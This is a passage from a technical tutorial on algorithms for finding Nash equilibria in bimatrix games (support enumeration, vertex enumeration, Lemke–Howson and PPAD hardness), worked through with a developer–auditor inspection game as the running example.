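
Suppose audits cost the auditor nothing. The auditor's payoffs are then (0, 0, 0) if the developer complies, (−2, 0, −2) if it skips area 1 and (−4, −4, 0) if it skips area 2. Compliance now has three best responses, because all three of the auditor's actions give it the same payoff, which makes the game degenerate.

The developer is willing to comply as long as the auditor checks area 1 with probability at least 1/4 and area 2 with probability at least 1/2. The game's only equilibria pair any such auditing policy with a developer who always complies. There are infinitely many, because these policies form a triangle with corners (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1/4, 3/4).

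In all of these equilibria the developer uses one strategy and the auditor uses two or three. A program that checks only equal-sized supports, and requires every strategy in them to have positive probability, would report that the game has no equilibrium. Von Stengel's version allows probabilities of zero and finds the three corners, but its output doesn't show that the points between them are equilibria too.

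We could also check supports of unequal size, which raises the number of pairs to (2ⁿ − 1)², or 49 instead of 19 for n = 3. But some of these pairs have fewer equations than unknowns. For example, if the developer's support is compliance alone and the auditor's is the two audits, the only equation for the auditor's probabilities is that they add up to 1. Audit 1 can then have any probability between 1/4 and 1/2, and to find this range the program has to solve the inequalities of step 4 together with the equations.

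Rounding makes this worse, because a computer that stores 1/3 as 0.3333 may treat a tie as a small difference, or a small difference as a tie. Programs that guarantee a complete list of equilibria therefore usually work with exact fractions.

### Trying small supports first

Often an analyst needs only one equilibrium, and then the order of the search greatly affects how long it takes. In *Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium*, Porter, Nudelman and Shoham (2005) start with pairs of supports of equal size, from the smallest up, and try unequal ones only if those fail. For each pair, they use a linear program that combines steps 2 to 4, and they stop at the first equilibrium they find.

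They also discard many pairs without solving anything. Once the search has picked a support for the row player, it drops every column whose payoff is strictly lower than some other column's against each chosen row, because such a column can't be a best response. It then checks whether any chosen row has a strictly lower payoff than some other row against every remaining column.

Suppose the developer's support in the audit example is comply and skip 1. Auditing area 2 is then worse for the auditor than staying away, whether the developer complies (−1 against 0) or skips area 1 (−3 against −2). If the auditor never audits area 2, complying always earns the developer 0 and skipping area 2 always earns 1, so the developer would never comply and no equilibrium has this support. This rules out three pairs of supports at once. Repeating the check for every support leaves three of the 19 pairs that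 need a linear program, and the third gives the equilibrium.

Porter and colleagues tested the search on GAMUT, a program that generates many kinds of games from the research literature, such as price competition and wars of attrition. They drew 100 games from each of 24 types, with 300 strategies per player, and allowed 30 minutes per game. They compared the search with Lemke–Howson, a 1964 method that follows a path to a single equilibrium and was the standard choice at the time of the test. The simple search had the lower median time on every type of game. It solved fewer games than Lemke–Howson on only one type, where it solved six fewer. On games with independent random payoffs, it solved every instance up to 1,000 strategies per player, while Lemke–Howson solved none with more than 600.

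This is consistent with the table above because the search tries small supports first and can stop at the first equilibrium. A game with 300 strategies per player has around 10¹⁷⁹ pairs of equal-sized supports, but only 90,000 of these have one strategy per side, and about two billion have two. The search usually stops early because many of the test games have an equilibrium in pure strategies. In a random n-by-n game, each cell has a 1/n chance of being the row player's best in its column and a 1/n chance of being the column player's best in its row. There are n² cells, so the game has one pure equilibrium on average, however large it is. Even Lemke–Howson, which isn't designed to look for small supports first, found equilibria that on average used at most ten of the 300 strategies per player.

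So the results depend as much on the test games as on the algorithm, as Porter and colleagues acknowledge. Their hardest games were those where the two players' payoffs are negatively correlated. The search slowed sharply as the correlation fell from 0 to −0.3, and at −0.9 neither method solved any games. These games have fewer equilibria, and these equilibria tend to use about half of each player's strategies, which is the size with the most supports to try.

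This is a problem for audits and red-teaming, where the two sides want mostly opposite things. If the correlation is exactly −1, the game is zero-sum (up to scaling) and linear programming solves it, but that shortcut doesn't work when the correlation is any weaker. In the audit example, the correlation between the developer's payoffs and the auditor's is about −0.44. A similar game with hundreds of strategies might well be hard to solve, though its payoffs wouldn't be random, and their structure could make it easier.

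### Listing corners instead of supports

Support enumeration wastes computation on mixtures that make two strategies equally good even when a third is better. Von Stengel points out that a geometric version of the problem avoids this.

For each mixture the auditor might use, we can list the columns it leaves out and the rows that are best responses to it. In the audit example, most mixtures have only one or two items on their lists. Seven have three: the three pure strategies, three mixtures of two columns, and the equilibrium mixture. These seven are corners of the best-response polytope, the shape defined by the inequalities of step 4. The developer also has seven such corners, and their lists contain the rows left out and the columns that are best responses.

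A corner from each side makes an equilibrium if their two lists together contain all six pure strategies, because then every strategy is either unused or a best response. For instance, the auditor's corner (0, 1/4, 3/4) leaves "no audit" unused and makes comply and skip 1 the developer's best responses. To match it, the developer would need a mixture of comply and skip 1 to which both audits are best responses, but none of the developer's seven corners is such a mixture.

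Mangasarian proposed a method of this kind in 1964. Its advantage is that there are far fewer corners than support pairs. *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel, 2024) gives a maximum number of corners per side that grows roughly as 2.6ⁿ/√n. At n = 20, that is about 40 million corners per side, compared with 138 billion support pairs. The growth is still exponential, and at n = 30 the maximum is 460 billion.

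*Enumeration of Nash equilibria for two-player games* (Avis, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2010) describes two refinements. The first, lrsnash, lists the corners of only one player's polytope and, for each corner, searches just the part of the other polytope that could match it. The second belongs to a family of methods that branch on one pure strategy at a time, treating it as either unused or a best response. It uses linear programs to detect early when a branch can't contain an equilibrium. Both refinements handle degenerate games by listing the extreme equilibria, which are corners such as those of the free-audit triangle. The remaining equilibria can be constructed from these.

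An earlier branching method, from the 1996 report *Enumeration of All Extreme Equilibria of Bimatrix Games*, handled random games with up to 29 strategies per player, as well as games of 700 by 5. A 29-by-29 game has about 3 × 10¹⁶ pairs of equal-sized supports, so the method must have skipped nearly all of them.

### Leaving the choice to an integer-programming solver

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers for these problems are very good, and the search for supports can be handed to them. Give each pure strategy a variable b that is either 0 or 1. For the developer's strategy i in the audit example, the main constraints are

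xᵢ ≤ 1 − bᵢ and u − (Ay)ᵢ ≤ 8bᵢ,

where u is at least the payoff of every row, and 8 is the gap between the developer's highest and lowest payoffs. If bᵢ = 1, the first constraint forces the strategy's probability to zero, and the second has no effect. If bᵢ = 0, the developer may use the strategy, but it has to earn the maximum. The auditor's strategies get the same treatment, so this game needs six such variables.

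The solver first lets each b take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. It then fixes the variables one by one. If no solution exists with a few of them fixed, it can skip every pair of supports that shares those choices.

In tests from 2005, the integer program was faster than Lemke–Howson on GAMUT games but slower than the simple search of Porter and colleagues. On games built so that every equilibrium has medium-sized supports, the integer program was far faster than that search, and Lemke–Howson also did well. No method is fastest on every game, and researchers have built games on which both support enumeration and Lemke–Howson take exponential time.

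An integer program can also look for a particular equilibrium. If we tell the solver to maximise the auditor's payoff, it returns the auditor's best equilibrium without listing the others. The problem remains NP-hard, so the solver can still take exponential time. *Enumeration of All Extreme Equilibria in Game Theory* (2003) uses the same type of program to produce complete lists for random games of up to 14 by 14.

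### How many equilibria can a game have?

Any method that lists all equilibria needs at least enough time to write them down, and there can be exponentially many. Suppose two labs each choose one of n reporting formats, and each receives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If both labs choose uniformly at random from the same nonempty set of formats, every format in the set has the same expected payoff and every other format earns 0, so this is an equilibrium. The n formats have 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty subsets, so the game has over a million equilibria when n = 20.

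In 1997 Quint and Shubik conjectured that no nondegenerate n-by-n game has more than 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria. Von Stengel refuted this in *New maximal numbers of equilibria in bimatrix games* (1999) with games that have about 2.4ⁿ/√n equilibria. His six-by-six counterexample has 75, more than the conjectured maximum of 63. The conjecture holds up to n = 4, and Ickstadt and colleagues have settled the last open case by showing that a five-by-five game has at most 31 equilibria. Their proof includes a computer check of 159,375 types of polytope.

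So no algorithm can list all equilibria of every game in polynomial time. Unlike most hardness results about equilibria, this one doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. Games of conflict tend to have far fewer equilibria than games of coordination, so for an audit, search time is probably a bigger problem than the length of the list.

A nondegenerate game always has an odd number of equilibria, so if a program returns two, either it has missed at least one or the game is degenerate.

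### Software

Gambit, a free game theory package, can compute all mixed equilibria of a two-player game. It uses exact fractions unless the user chooses faster floating-point arithmetic, and since version 16.3.0 it can use lrsnash for the computation. Nashpy, a Python library, offers support enumeration and vertex enumeration and is suited to small games.

Debian's manual page for lrsnash lists two faster variants. One uses 64-bit numbers and runs three to four times as fast, and the other uses 128-bit numbers and runs about twice as fast. Both give exact results, and stop if a number grows too large to store. According to the same page, swapping the two payoff tables can change the running time significantly, so it may be worth trying both orders on a large game.

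Savani's web page *Solve a Bimatrix Game* runs the same software for small games, with nothing to install. As of January 2026 it accepts at most 15 strategies per player, which is a limit of the website rather than the method, and Savani offers to help with larger games. A 15-by-15 game has about 155 million pairs of equal-sized supports, but at most about 341,000 corners on each side.

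## How do linear complementarity methods find one equilibrium?

The algorithm that Lemke and Howson published in 1964 finds an equilibrium by following a path, whereas support enumeration and corner enumeration work through a long list of candidates. The algorithm starts at an artificial point that isn't an equilibrium, moves from corner to corner of the two best-response polytopes, and stops at an equilibrium. There is only one way to continue from each corner, so it never has to backtrack, though the path may be very long.

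### The equilibrium conditions as a complementarity problem

By the best-response condition, each of the developer's strategies in an equilibrium is either unused or earns the maximum payoff u. We can write this as

xᵢ(u − (Ay)ᵢ) = 0 for every row i.

The second factor is a slack variable, the amount by which strategy i falls short of the best response. Neither factor can be negative, so at least one must be zero. A system of linear inequalities with such pairs is called a linear complementarity problem (LCP). In a zero-sum game, the optimal solutions of the two linear programs satisfy these conditions automatically. A general-sum game has no such pair of programs, so an algorithm has to enforce the conditions itself.

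Two changes make the system simpler. The first is to add 6 to all the developer's payoffs in the audit example and 5 to all the auditor's. This leaves the best responses as they were and makes the best available payoff positive for both players, whatever the opponent does. The second is to divide the probabilities by these payoffs, as we did with the zero-sum linear program. Let p = x/v be the developer's scaled probabilities and q = y/u the auditor's, where u and v are now the increased best-response payoffs of the developer and the auditor. The slack variables r (for the developer's strategies) and s (for the auditor's) are then

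r₁ = 1 − 6q₁ − 6q₂ − 6q₃ (comply)
r₂ = 1 − 8q₁ − 8q₃ (skip 1)
r₃ = 1 − 7q₁ − 7q₂ − 5q₃ (skip 2)

s₁ = 1 − 5p₁ − 3p₂ − p₃ (no audit)
s₂ = 1 − 4p₁ − 4p₂ (audit 1)
s₃ = 1 − 4p₁ − 2p₂ − 4p₃ (audit 2).

Solving the LCP means finding values of the twelve variables such that none is negative and all six products p₁r₁, p₂r₂, p₃r₃, q₁s₁, q₂s₂ and q₃s₃ are zero. One solution is p = (1/12, 1/6, 1/12) and q = (1/24, 1/24, 1/12), which makes every slack variable zero. Dividing each vector by its sum gives the equilibrium we already know, x = (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and y = (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). We can also calculate the payoffs from the sums. The entries of q add up to 1/6, so u is 6, and subtracting the 6 that we added gives the developer a payoff of 0.

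The LCP has one other solution, called the artificial equilibrium, in which p and q are zero and every slack variable is 1. It isn't a pair of strategies, since zeros can't be rescaled to add up to 1, but the algorithm starts there.

### Labels

The inequalities p ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0 define a solid with six flat faces, the developer's best-response polytope, and q ≥ 0 and r ≥ 0 define the auditor's. We label each face with a pure strategy. On the developer's polytope, the face where p₁ = 0 is labeled "comply" because the developer doesn't use that strategy there, and the face where s₁ = 0 is labeled "no audit" because that is a best response for the auditor. The auditor's polytope is labeled the same way, with the roles reversed. These labels are the items on the lists in the previous section, and each polytope has the seven corners described there plus the artificial one at zero.

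Three faces meet at each corner, so a corner has three labels. The edge between two neighbouring corners has two labels, which both corners share. As in corner enumeration, a pair of corners, one from each polytope, is a solution exactly when the two corners together have all six labels.

### Following the path

The algorithm starts at the artificial equilibrium, where the developer's corner has the labels "comply", "skip 1" and "skip 2", and the auditor's corner has the labels "no audit", "audit 1" and "audit 2". We choose one label to drop temporarily, say "skip 1". The developer's point then moves off the face with that label, along the only edge that keeps the other two, until it reaches a new corner and picks up a new label.

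That corner is the pure strategy of skipping area 1. The auditor's best response is to audit area 1, so the developer's point picks up the label "audit 1". The auditor's corner already has this label because the auditor isn't using any strategy yet. The auditor's point drops the duplicate and moves to auditing area 1, where it picks up "skip 2", the developer's best response. The developer's corner already has that label, so the developer's point drops it, and the two sides keep taking turns until one of them picks up "skip 1" again.

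| Step | Who moves | Label dropped | New strategy | Label picked up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | developer | skip 1 | (0, 1, 0) | audit 1 |
| 2 | auditor | audit 1 | (0, 1, 0) | skip 2 |
| 3 | developer | skip 2 | (0, 2/3, 1/3) | audit 2 |
| 4 | auditor | audit 2 | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | comply |
| 5 | developer | comply | (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | no audit |
| 6 | auditor | no audit | (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | skip 1 |

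In step 3, the developer starts to skip area 2 some of the time. Auditing area 1 remains the auditor's best response until the developer skips area 2 a third of the time, when auditing area 2 becomes equally good. In step 4, the auditor shifts from area 1 to area 2 until complying earns the developer as much as skipping area 2. Step 6 restores the missing label, so the pair has all six labels and is an equilibrium.

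The other five starting labels lead to the same equilibrium, also in six steps. No path could be shorter, because the equilibrium uses all six pure strategies and each step brings in at most one.

### One step as a calculation

A computer stores the polytopes as two systems of equations and updates them at each step with an operation called a pivot, which the simplex algorithm for linear programs also uses. At any corner, three of the six variables in a system are zero. The equations, arranged to express the other three variables in terms of these, are called a tableau.

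The equations for s₁, s₂ and s₃ above are the developer's first tableau, with p₁, p₂ and p₃ at zero. Dropping "skip 1" means letting p₂ increase. How far can it go? The first equation requires 1 − 3p₂ ≥ 0, so p₂ can be at most 1/3. The second limits it to 1/4 and the third to 1/2. The smallest limit comes first, so p₂ stops at 1/4, where s₂ reaches zero and the developer's point picks up "audit 1". Solving the second equation for p₂ and substituting the result into the other two gives the next tableau:

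s₁ = 1/4 − 2p₁ − p₃ + (3/4)s₂
p₂ = 1/4 − p₁ − (1/4)s₂
s₃ = 1/2 − 2p₁ − 4p₃ + (1/2)s₂.

The developer's point moves again in step 3, when p₃ increases from zero. The first equation limits p₃ to 1/4 and the third limits it to 1/8, so s₃ reaches zero first and the new label is "audit 2". The point is now at the corner p = (0, 1/4, 1/8), which rescales to x = (0, 2/3, 1/3), as in the table.

When a variable reaches zero, its complement is the next to increase. When s₂ reaches zero, q₂ increases, and when r₃ reaches zero, p₃ increases. Von Stengel points out that this rule is the only difference from the simplex algorithm, which picks a variable that improves the objective of the linear program.

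With n strategies per player, each pivot updates about n² numbers, so it takes around a million operations when n is 1,000. Rounding errors could make the algorithm pick the wrong variable and leave the path, so careful implementations store the tableau as whole numbers with a common denominator. This keeps the tableau exact and avoids simplifying fractions at every pivot.

### The path as a shrinking subsidy

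Von Stengel also describes an economic interpretation of the path, which he credits to Wilson and van den Elzen. Suppose someone pays the developer a subsidy for skipping area 1. After step 2, the developer skips area 1 and the auditor audits it. Without the subsidy, the developer would earn −6, compared with 1 for skipping area 2. A subsidy of 7 raises the −6 to 1, so the developer gains nothing by switching. The auditor is already playing a best response, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium of the subsidised game.

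The rest of the path also consists of equilibria of subsidised games. The subsidy stays at 7 during step 3 and falls to 2 in step 4, as the auditor spends less time on area 1. It stays at 2 during step 5 and reaches zero in step 6, which gives an equilibrium of the original game.

Homotopy methods start from an easy problem and gradually change it into the one we want to solve. They are common in economics, and this connection matters for the hardness results below.

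### Why the path must end, and why equilibria come in odd numbers

Assume the game is nondegenerate and "skip 1" is still the label that may be missing. A pair of corners that has every label except "skip 1" has one duplicate label. Dropping the duplicate from either corner gives an edge to follow, so exactly two edges lead away from the pair. The path arrives along one and leaves along the other. If a pair has all six labels, only one edge leads away, the one that drops "skip 1".

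The path therefore can't return to a pair it has already visited, because that pair would need a third edge. It can't return to the start either, because the start has only one edge. There are finitely many pairs, so the path must end, and it can only end at another pair with all the labels. This proves, without relying on Nash's theorem, that every nondegenerate game has an equilibrium. The complexity class PPAD, which a later section explains, is based on an abstract version of this argument.

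The same reasoning shows that the number of equilibria is odd. The edges form separate paths and perhaps some closed loops. Every path has two ends, so the number of ends is even. One of them is the artificial equilibrium, and the others are the equilibria of the game.

*Unit Vector Games* (Savani and von Stengel, 2016) also shows that once the path leaves a corner of either polytope, it never returns to that corner. If it returned to one of the developer's corners, that corner would be paired with at least three different corners of the auditor's polytope. Those three would all share n − 1 labels and so lie on one straight line, but a line can contain at most two corners of a polytope. The path in the audit example therefore has at most 14 steps, since each side has only seven corners to move to. In a 20-by-20 game, each side has at most about 40 million corners, so the path has at most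 about 80 million steps. The actual number is usually far lower, but the limit grows exponentially with n.

### Equilibria that the path misses

The algorithm finds one equilibrium, which can depend on the starting label. If the game has an equilibrium in pure strategies, some starting label leads to it in two steps. For example, if row 3 and column 5 are best responses to each other, we can start by giving up the label for row 3. The first player moves to row 3, which picks up the label for column 5. The second player then moves to column 5, which picks up the label for row 3 again.

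The method may be unable to reach other equilibria. Each equilibrium of a nondegenerate game has an index of +1 or −1, given by the sign of a determinant. The artificial equilibrium has index −1, and the two ends of a path always have opposite indices, so a run from the artificial equilibrium can only end at an equilibrium with index +1. A game with k equilibria of index +1 has k − 1 of index −1, and no starting label leads directly to any of those k − 1.

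For example, the three-by-two game from the first section has three equilibria, and no run from the artificial equilibrium finds the one in which the row player uses row 1 with probability 2/3 and row 2 with probability 1/3. But the algorithm can also start at any equilibrium it has already found. If we start at the game's pure equilibrium and drop the label for row 2, the path leads to this equilibrium.

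Restarting doesn't always find another equilibrium, though. Robert Wilson found a three-by-three game with three equilibria in which every starting label leads to the same one. The other two are connected only to each other, so restarting can't reach them.

Linear complementarity methods can easily miss most of the equilibria when a game has many. In a game where two labs try to choose the same reporting format, each starting label leads to a pure equilibrium in two steps. With 20 formats, direct runs find 20 of the more than one million equilibria.

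An analyst who runs the algorithm once picks an equilibrium more or less arbitrarily, and another one might be much better for the auditor. Running it from every starting label takes little computation, but finding only one equilibrium this way doesn't prove that there are no others.

### Breaking ties

In degenerate games, two variables can reach zero at the same time. It is then unclear which label to drop next, and a careless rule for choosing could make the algorithm loop.

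If audits cost nothing in the audit example and we start by dropping the label "comply", the developer's point moves to the strategy of always complying. All three of the auditor's options are then equally good, so the developer's point picks up three labels at once.

The standard remedy, which Lemke and Howson suggested, is to imagine a tiny change to the game. We replace the constant 1 in the three equations for s by 1 + ε, 1 + ε² and 1 + ε³, where ε is a very small positive number. The addition is smallest for "audit 2", so s₃ reaches zero just before the others, which breaks the tie. The program doesn't need a value for ε, because it can compare the coefficients of 1, ε, ε² and ε³ in that order. This is called the lexicographic method because it resembles comparing words letter by letter. It guarantees that the path is unique and ends at an equilibrium of the original game.

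In the free-audit game, the path ends with a developer who always complies and an auditor who plays (0, 1/4, 3/4). If we list the auditor's three options in the opposite order, the tie breaks the other way and the path ends with the auditor playing (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). Both policies are corners of the triangle of equilibrium policies found earlier, but the first requires an audit every time and the second leaves a quarter of developers unaudited. The order of the columns in a degenerate game can therefore change the advice an auditor receives.

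### Lemke's more general algorithm

Lemke and Howson's method works only for LCPs that come from two-player games. In 1965 Lemke published an algorithm for a wider class. A general LCP asks for a vector z such that

z ≥ 0, w = b − Cz ≥ 0, and zᵢwᵢ = 0 for every i,

where the matrix C and the vector b are given. For our games, z combines p and q, and every entry of b is 1. This makes z = 0 a valid starting point, since w is then positive. If b has negative entries, z = 0 violates some of the inequalities.

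Lemke's algorithm adds an extra variable z₀ that raises every entry of w. We start with z = 0 and make z₀ just large enough that no entry of w is negative. Some entry wᵢ is then exactly zero, so its complement zᵢ increases next. The algorithm then follows the same rule as before until z₀ falls to zero. Unlike the Lemke–Howson path, this one can fail, because a variable may increase forever without any other reaching zero. Several known conditions on C rule this out.

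The extra variable gives the analyst more control over where the path begins. Von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman showed in 2002 that Lemke's algorithm can follow a version of the tracing procedure, a method that Harsanyi and Selten proposed for selecting one equilibrium of a game. Each player starts with a guess, called a prior, about what the opponent will do, and at first responds only to that prior. Along the path, each player responds to a mixture of the prior and the opponent's current strategy, and the path ends when the weight on the prior reaches zero. In the audit example, if both sides first assume that the other picks each option with probability 1/3, the path starts with the developer skipping area 2 and the auditor auditing it.

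For an audit or a red-teaming exercise, the prior might come from past behaviour, which is a better basis for choosing an equilibrium than the order of the columns. Most path-following methods for two-player games are special cases of Lemke's algorithm, according to von Stengel. Lemke's algorithm also works on a compact description of games with several moves, which avoids listing every complete plan as a separate strategy.

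### Games with exponentially long paths

For decades, nobody knew whether choosing a good starting label could always keep the Lemke–Howson path short. Klee and Minty showed in 1972 that the simplex algorithm can take exponentially many steps on some linear programs, at least with one particular rule for choosing the next variable. In the Lemke–Howson algorithm, the only choice is the starting label, so showing that it is slow requires finding games in which even the shortest of the possible paths is long, as McLennan and Tourky (2010) point out in *Imitation Games and Computation*.

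In *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games*, Savani and von Stengel (2006) constructed such games by choosing the polytopes first and then deriving the payoffs from them. Both players' polytopes in their d-by-d games are dual cyclic polytopes, which have as many corners as possible for their dimension and number of faces. These polytopes are also easy to describe. If the 2d faces are numbered in a suitable order, each corner can be written as a string of 2d digits, with a 1 for every face that the corner lies on and a 0 for every other face. A string with d ones represents a corner exactly when every run of ones between two zeros has even length. With d = 4, for example, 01101100 represents a corner, but 01110100 doesn't, because it has runs of three and one.

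Moving along an edge turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1, so we can follow the path by manipulating strings, without doing arithmetic with payoffs. Long paths contain copies of the paths for smaller games, which gives formulas for their lengths. In Savani's thesis, *Finding Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games*, the lengths of the longest paths for d = 2, 4, 6 and so on are every third Fibonacci number. The longest path grows in proportion to φ^(3d/2), where φ ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio, so each additional strategy per player roughly doubles its length. The shortest path grows in proportion to φ^(3d/4), so each additional strategy per player lengthens it by about 43%.

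Ignoring the constant factor, the shortest path for d = 100 has about 5 × 10¹⁵ steps. A computer that performs a million pivots per second would need about 150 years to follow it. Trying all 200 starting labels in parallel wouldn't help, since each leads to a path at least this long.

Some methods can solve these games quickly, though. Each game has a single equilibrium, which uses every strategy of both players. A square game has only one pair of supports that includes every strategy, so a program that tried that pair first would find the equilibrium immediately.

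To rule out this shortcut, Savani and von Stengel extended the construction to games with d rows and 2d columns, and shuffled the columns at random. The row player still uses every row in equilibrium, but the column player uses only some of the columns. A program that guesses supports has to try exponentially many on average, and the Lemke–Howson path is still exponentially long. Someone who knows how the games were built can undo the shuffling and find an equilibrium quickly, but this doesn't help with other games. Savani suspected that methods that enumerate corners are also slow on these games, but he didn't analyse them.

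### A simpler construction

The original games need two complicated polytopes. Savani and von Stengel later needed only one, by using unit vector games. In these games, each column of the row player's payoff table contains a single 1, and every other entry is 0. Each column therefore has exactly one row that is a best response to it. The column player's payoffs can be anything.

We can now replace each column's label with the label of that row. A corner of the row player's polytope that has all the row labels then corresponds to an equilibrium of the game, so we no longer need the column player's polytope. The Lemke–Howson path on the two polytopes becomes a path on the row player's polytope alone.

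The idea builds on two earlier results. In 1994 Walter Morris constructed single polytopes on which all paths of this kind are exponentially long. These polytopes can be interpreted as symmetric games, in which both players have the same strategies and payoffs, and the paths lead to equilibria in which both players play the same strategy. But these games also have other equilibria, which the ordinary Lemke–Howson algorithm finds very quickly. McLennan and Tourky eliminated those equilibria and kept the long paths by using imitation games, in which one player earns 1 for choosing the same strategy as the other and 0 otherwise.

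Imitation games are square, so support enumeration can again try the full supports first. Unit vector games don't have to be square, and Savani and von Stengel use ones with m rows and 3m columns, where m is even. Each game has 3^(m/2) equilibria, all of which use every row and m of the columns. A game with 20 rows and 60 columns has 59,049 equilibria, but there are about 4 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose 20 columns. A program that picks them at random would have to test about 71 billion sets, on average, to find an equilibrium.

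The Lemke–Howson paths in these games grow more slowly than in the original ones. The length of the shortest path grows in proportion to (1 + √2)^(m/4), which, ignoring the constant factor, is about 80 for m = 20, 4 billion for m = 100 and 10¹⁹ for m = 200. At m = 20, the algorithm would still find an equilibrium easily, while random support guessing would be slow. Both methods become impractical as m grows, but Lemke–Howson does so at a much larger m.

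### Is there a shortcut to the end of the path?

Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010) prove in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* that finding any of the equilibria that the Lemke–Howson algorithm could return is PSPACE-complete. There is therefore very unlikely to be a fast way to find the end of a long Lemke–Howson path without following it.

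PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. The Lemke–Howson algorithm needs only polynomial memory because it stores only the current tableau. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, which includes all of NP. A polynomial-time way to find the end of the path would therefore give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in PSPACE.

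This is a much stronger statement than saying that equilibria are hard to find. The problem behind PPAD also involves a path with a known start, but the end of any path is a valid answer. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) notes that there is "no requirement that we find the end of any specific line". Requiring an equilibrium that this particular algorithm would find makes the problem harder, and an analyst who needs only some equilibrium has no reason to require it.

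The result matters more if the path is meant to justify the choice of equilibrium. Goldberg and colleagues prove that Harsanyi and Selten's selection process and several other homotopy methods are also PSPACE-complete. Suppose an auditor claims that its policy is the one this process selects from an agreed prior. The developer can easily check that the policy is part of an equilibrium. But unless NP equals PSPACE, there is in general no short proof that it is the selected one, so the developer might have to repeat the calculation.

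### What happens on ordinary games

The games with exponentially long paths are carefully constructed, and nothing suggests that an audit would produce one by accident. In tests by Porter and colleagues, the Lemke–Howson algorithm solved many games with 300 strategies per player. In a hard square game of that size, even the shortest path would have around 10⁴⁷ steps, so typical paths are clearly far shorter. The equilibria it found in the tests had small supports, and a path that adds strategies one at a time can reach such an equilibrium quickly.

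The Lemke–Howson algorithm can do well even where trying small supports first fails. Savani and von Stengel give permutation games as an example. In these games, both players have n strategies, and each strategy is the best response to exactly one of the opponent's. If the best responses are assigned at random, the game has n equilibria on average, but with probability 1/n it has only one, which uses every strategy. In that case, a search that starts with small supports takes exponential time, while the Lemke–Howson path adds the strategies one at a time and takes the fewest steps possible. This is a mathematical argument rather than a timing test, but it agrees with the 2005 tests in which the algorithm did well on games with medium-sized supports.

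The same tests were less encouraging for games of strong conflict, where the Lemke–Howson algorithm failed along with the search through small supports.

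## Why is no fast exact algorithm expected?

Every exact method for general-sum games described so far takes exponential time on some games. The simplex algorithm also takes exponential time on some linear programs, but in 1979 Khachiyan found a method that solves all of them in polynomial time. For decades, researchers had reason to hope that a similar method existed for general-sum games.

In 2006 Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng gave strong evidence that no fast exact algorithm exists. They proved that a fast algorithm for finding equilibria of two-player games would also give a fast algorithm for every problem in a class called PPAD, including problems for which researchers have sought one for just as long without success. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) gives the full proof and extends it to approximate equilibria.

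### Why NP-completeness is the wrong notion

Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and an NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true, or reporting that none exist.

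A proposed equilibrium is easy to check with the best-response condition. But finding one is almost certainly not NP-complete, because an equilibrium always exists. Roughgarden gives the argument, which is due to Megiddo and Papadimitriou.

If satisfiability could be converted into the problem of finding an equilibrium, one fast procedure would turn a formula into a game, and another would turn any equilibrium of that game into values that satisfy the formula, or into the answer "no" if no such values exist. By Nash's theorem, the game has an equilibrium even when the formula is unsatisfiable. Anyone given that equilibrium could check it, run the second procedure and get "no", so the equilibrium would be a short proof that the formula has no solution. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof, and NP would equal the class co-NP. According to Goldberg, complexity theorists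 consider this almost as unlikely as P = NP.

The argument applies only to problems whose solutions always exist and are easy to check. A shortest tour through a list of cities always exists, yet finding it is NP-hard. The argument doesn't cover this problem because nobody knows a quick way to confirm that a given tour is the shortest.

Search problems with both properties form a class called TFNP, which also includes factoring whole numbers. TFNP doesn't seem to have a hardest problem, so finding equilibria probably can't be proved to be the hardest problem in the class. Its members have solutions for unrelated reasons. Number theory guarantees that every number has a factorisation, and topology guarantees that every game has an equilibrium. In the early 1990s Christos Papadimitriou therefore proposed grouping these problems by the argument that guarantees a solution. PPAD ("polynomial parity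 argument, directed") is the group of problems that have solutions because a directed path with a known start must have an end.

### The End-of-Line problem

If points are connected by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out of it, the arrows form separate lines and closed loops. Given the start of one line, the task is to find any other point where a line starts or ends.

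This would be easy with a list of all the arrows, but the End-of-Line problem provides only two logic circuits, S and P. Each point is a string of n bits. S computes a point's successor, and P computes its predecessor. An arrow leads from v to w exactly when S(v) = w and P(w) = v.

In one instance with n = 2, S turns the string ab into b followed by the opposite of a. P turns cd into the opposite of d followed by c, except that P(00) = 00, which marks 00 as the known start.

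| Point v | S(v) | P(v) | Arrow from | Arrow to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 01 | 00 | none | 01 |
| 01 | 11 | 00 | 00 | 11 |
| 11 | 10 | 01 | 01 | 10 |
| 10 | 00 | 11 | 11 | none |

The points form a single line, 00 → 01 → 11 → 10. S maps 10 back to 00, but P(00) is not 10, so there is no arrow from 10 to 00, and 10 is the solution.

A third bit would add four more points. If two of them formed a second line, both of its ends would also be solutions, for a total of three. The number of solutions is always odd, for the same reason that the number of equilibria in a nondegenerate game is odd.

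With 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ points, though the circuits may have only a few hundred gates. Following the line from its known start always leads to a solution, but it can take close to 2ⁿ steps. To do better in every case, an algorithm would have to find the end of some line by analysing the circuits, which seems very hard when the circuits can be arbitrary.

A problem belongs to PPAD if we can convert it to End-of-Line in polynomial time. It is PPAD-complete if we can also convert End-of-Line to it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in PPAD.

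### Two-player games belong to PPAD

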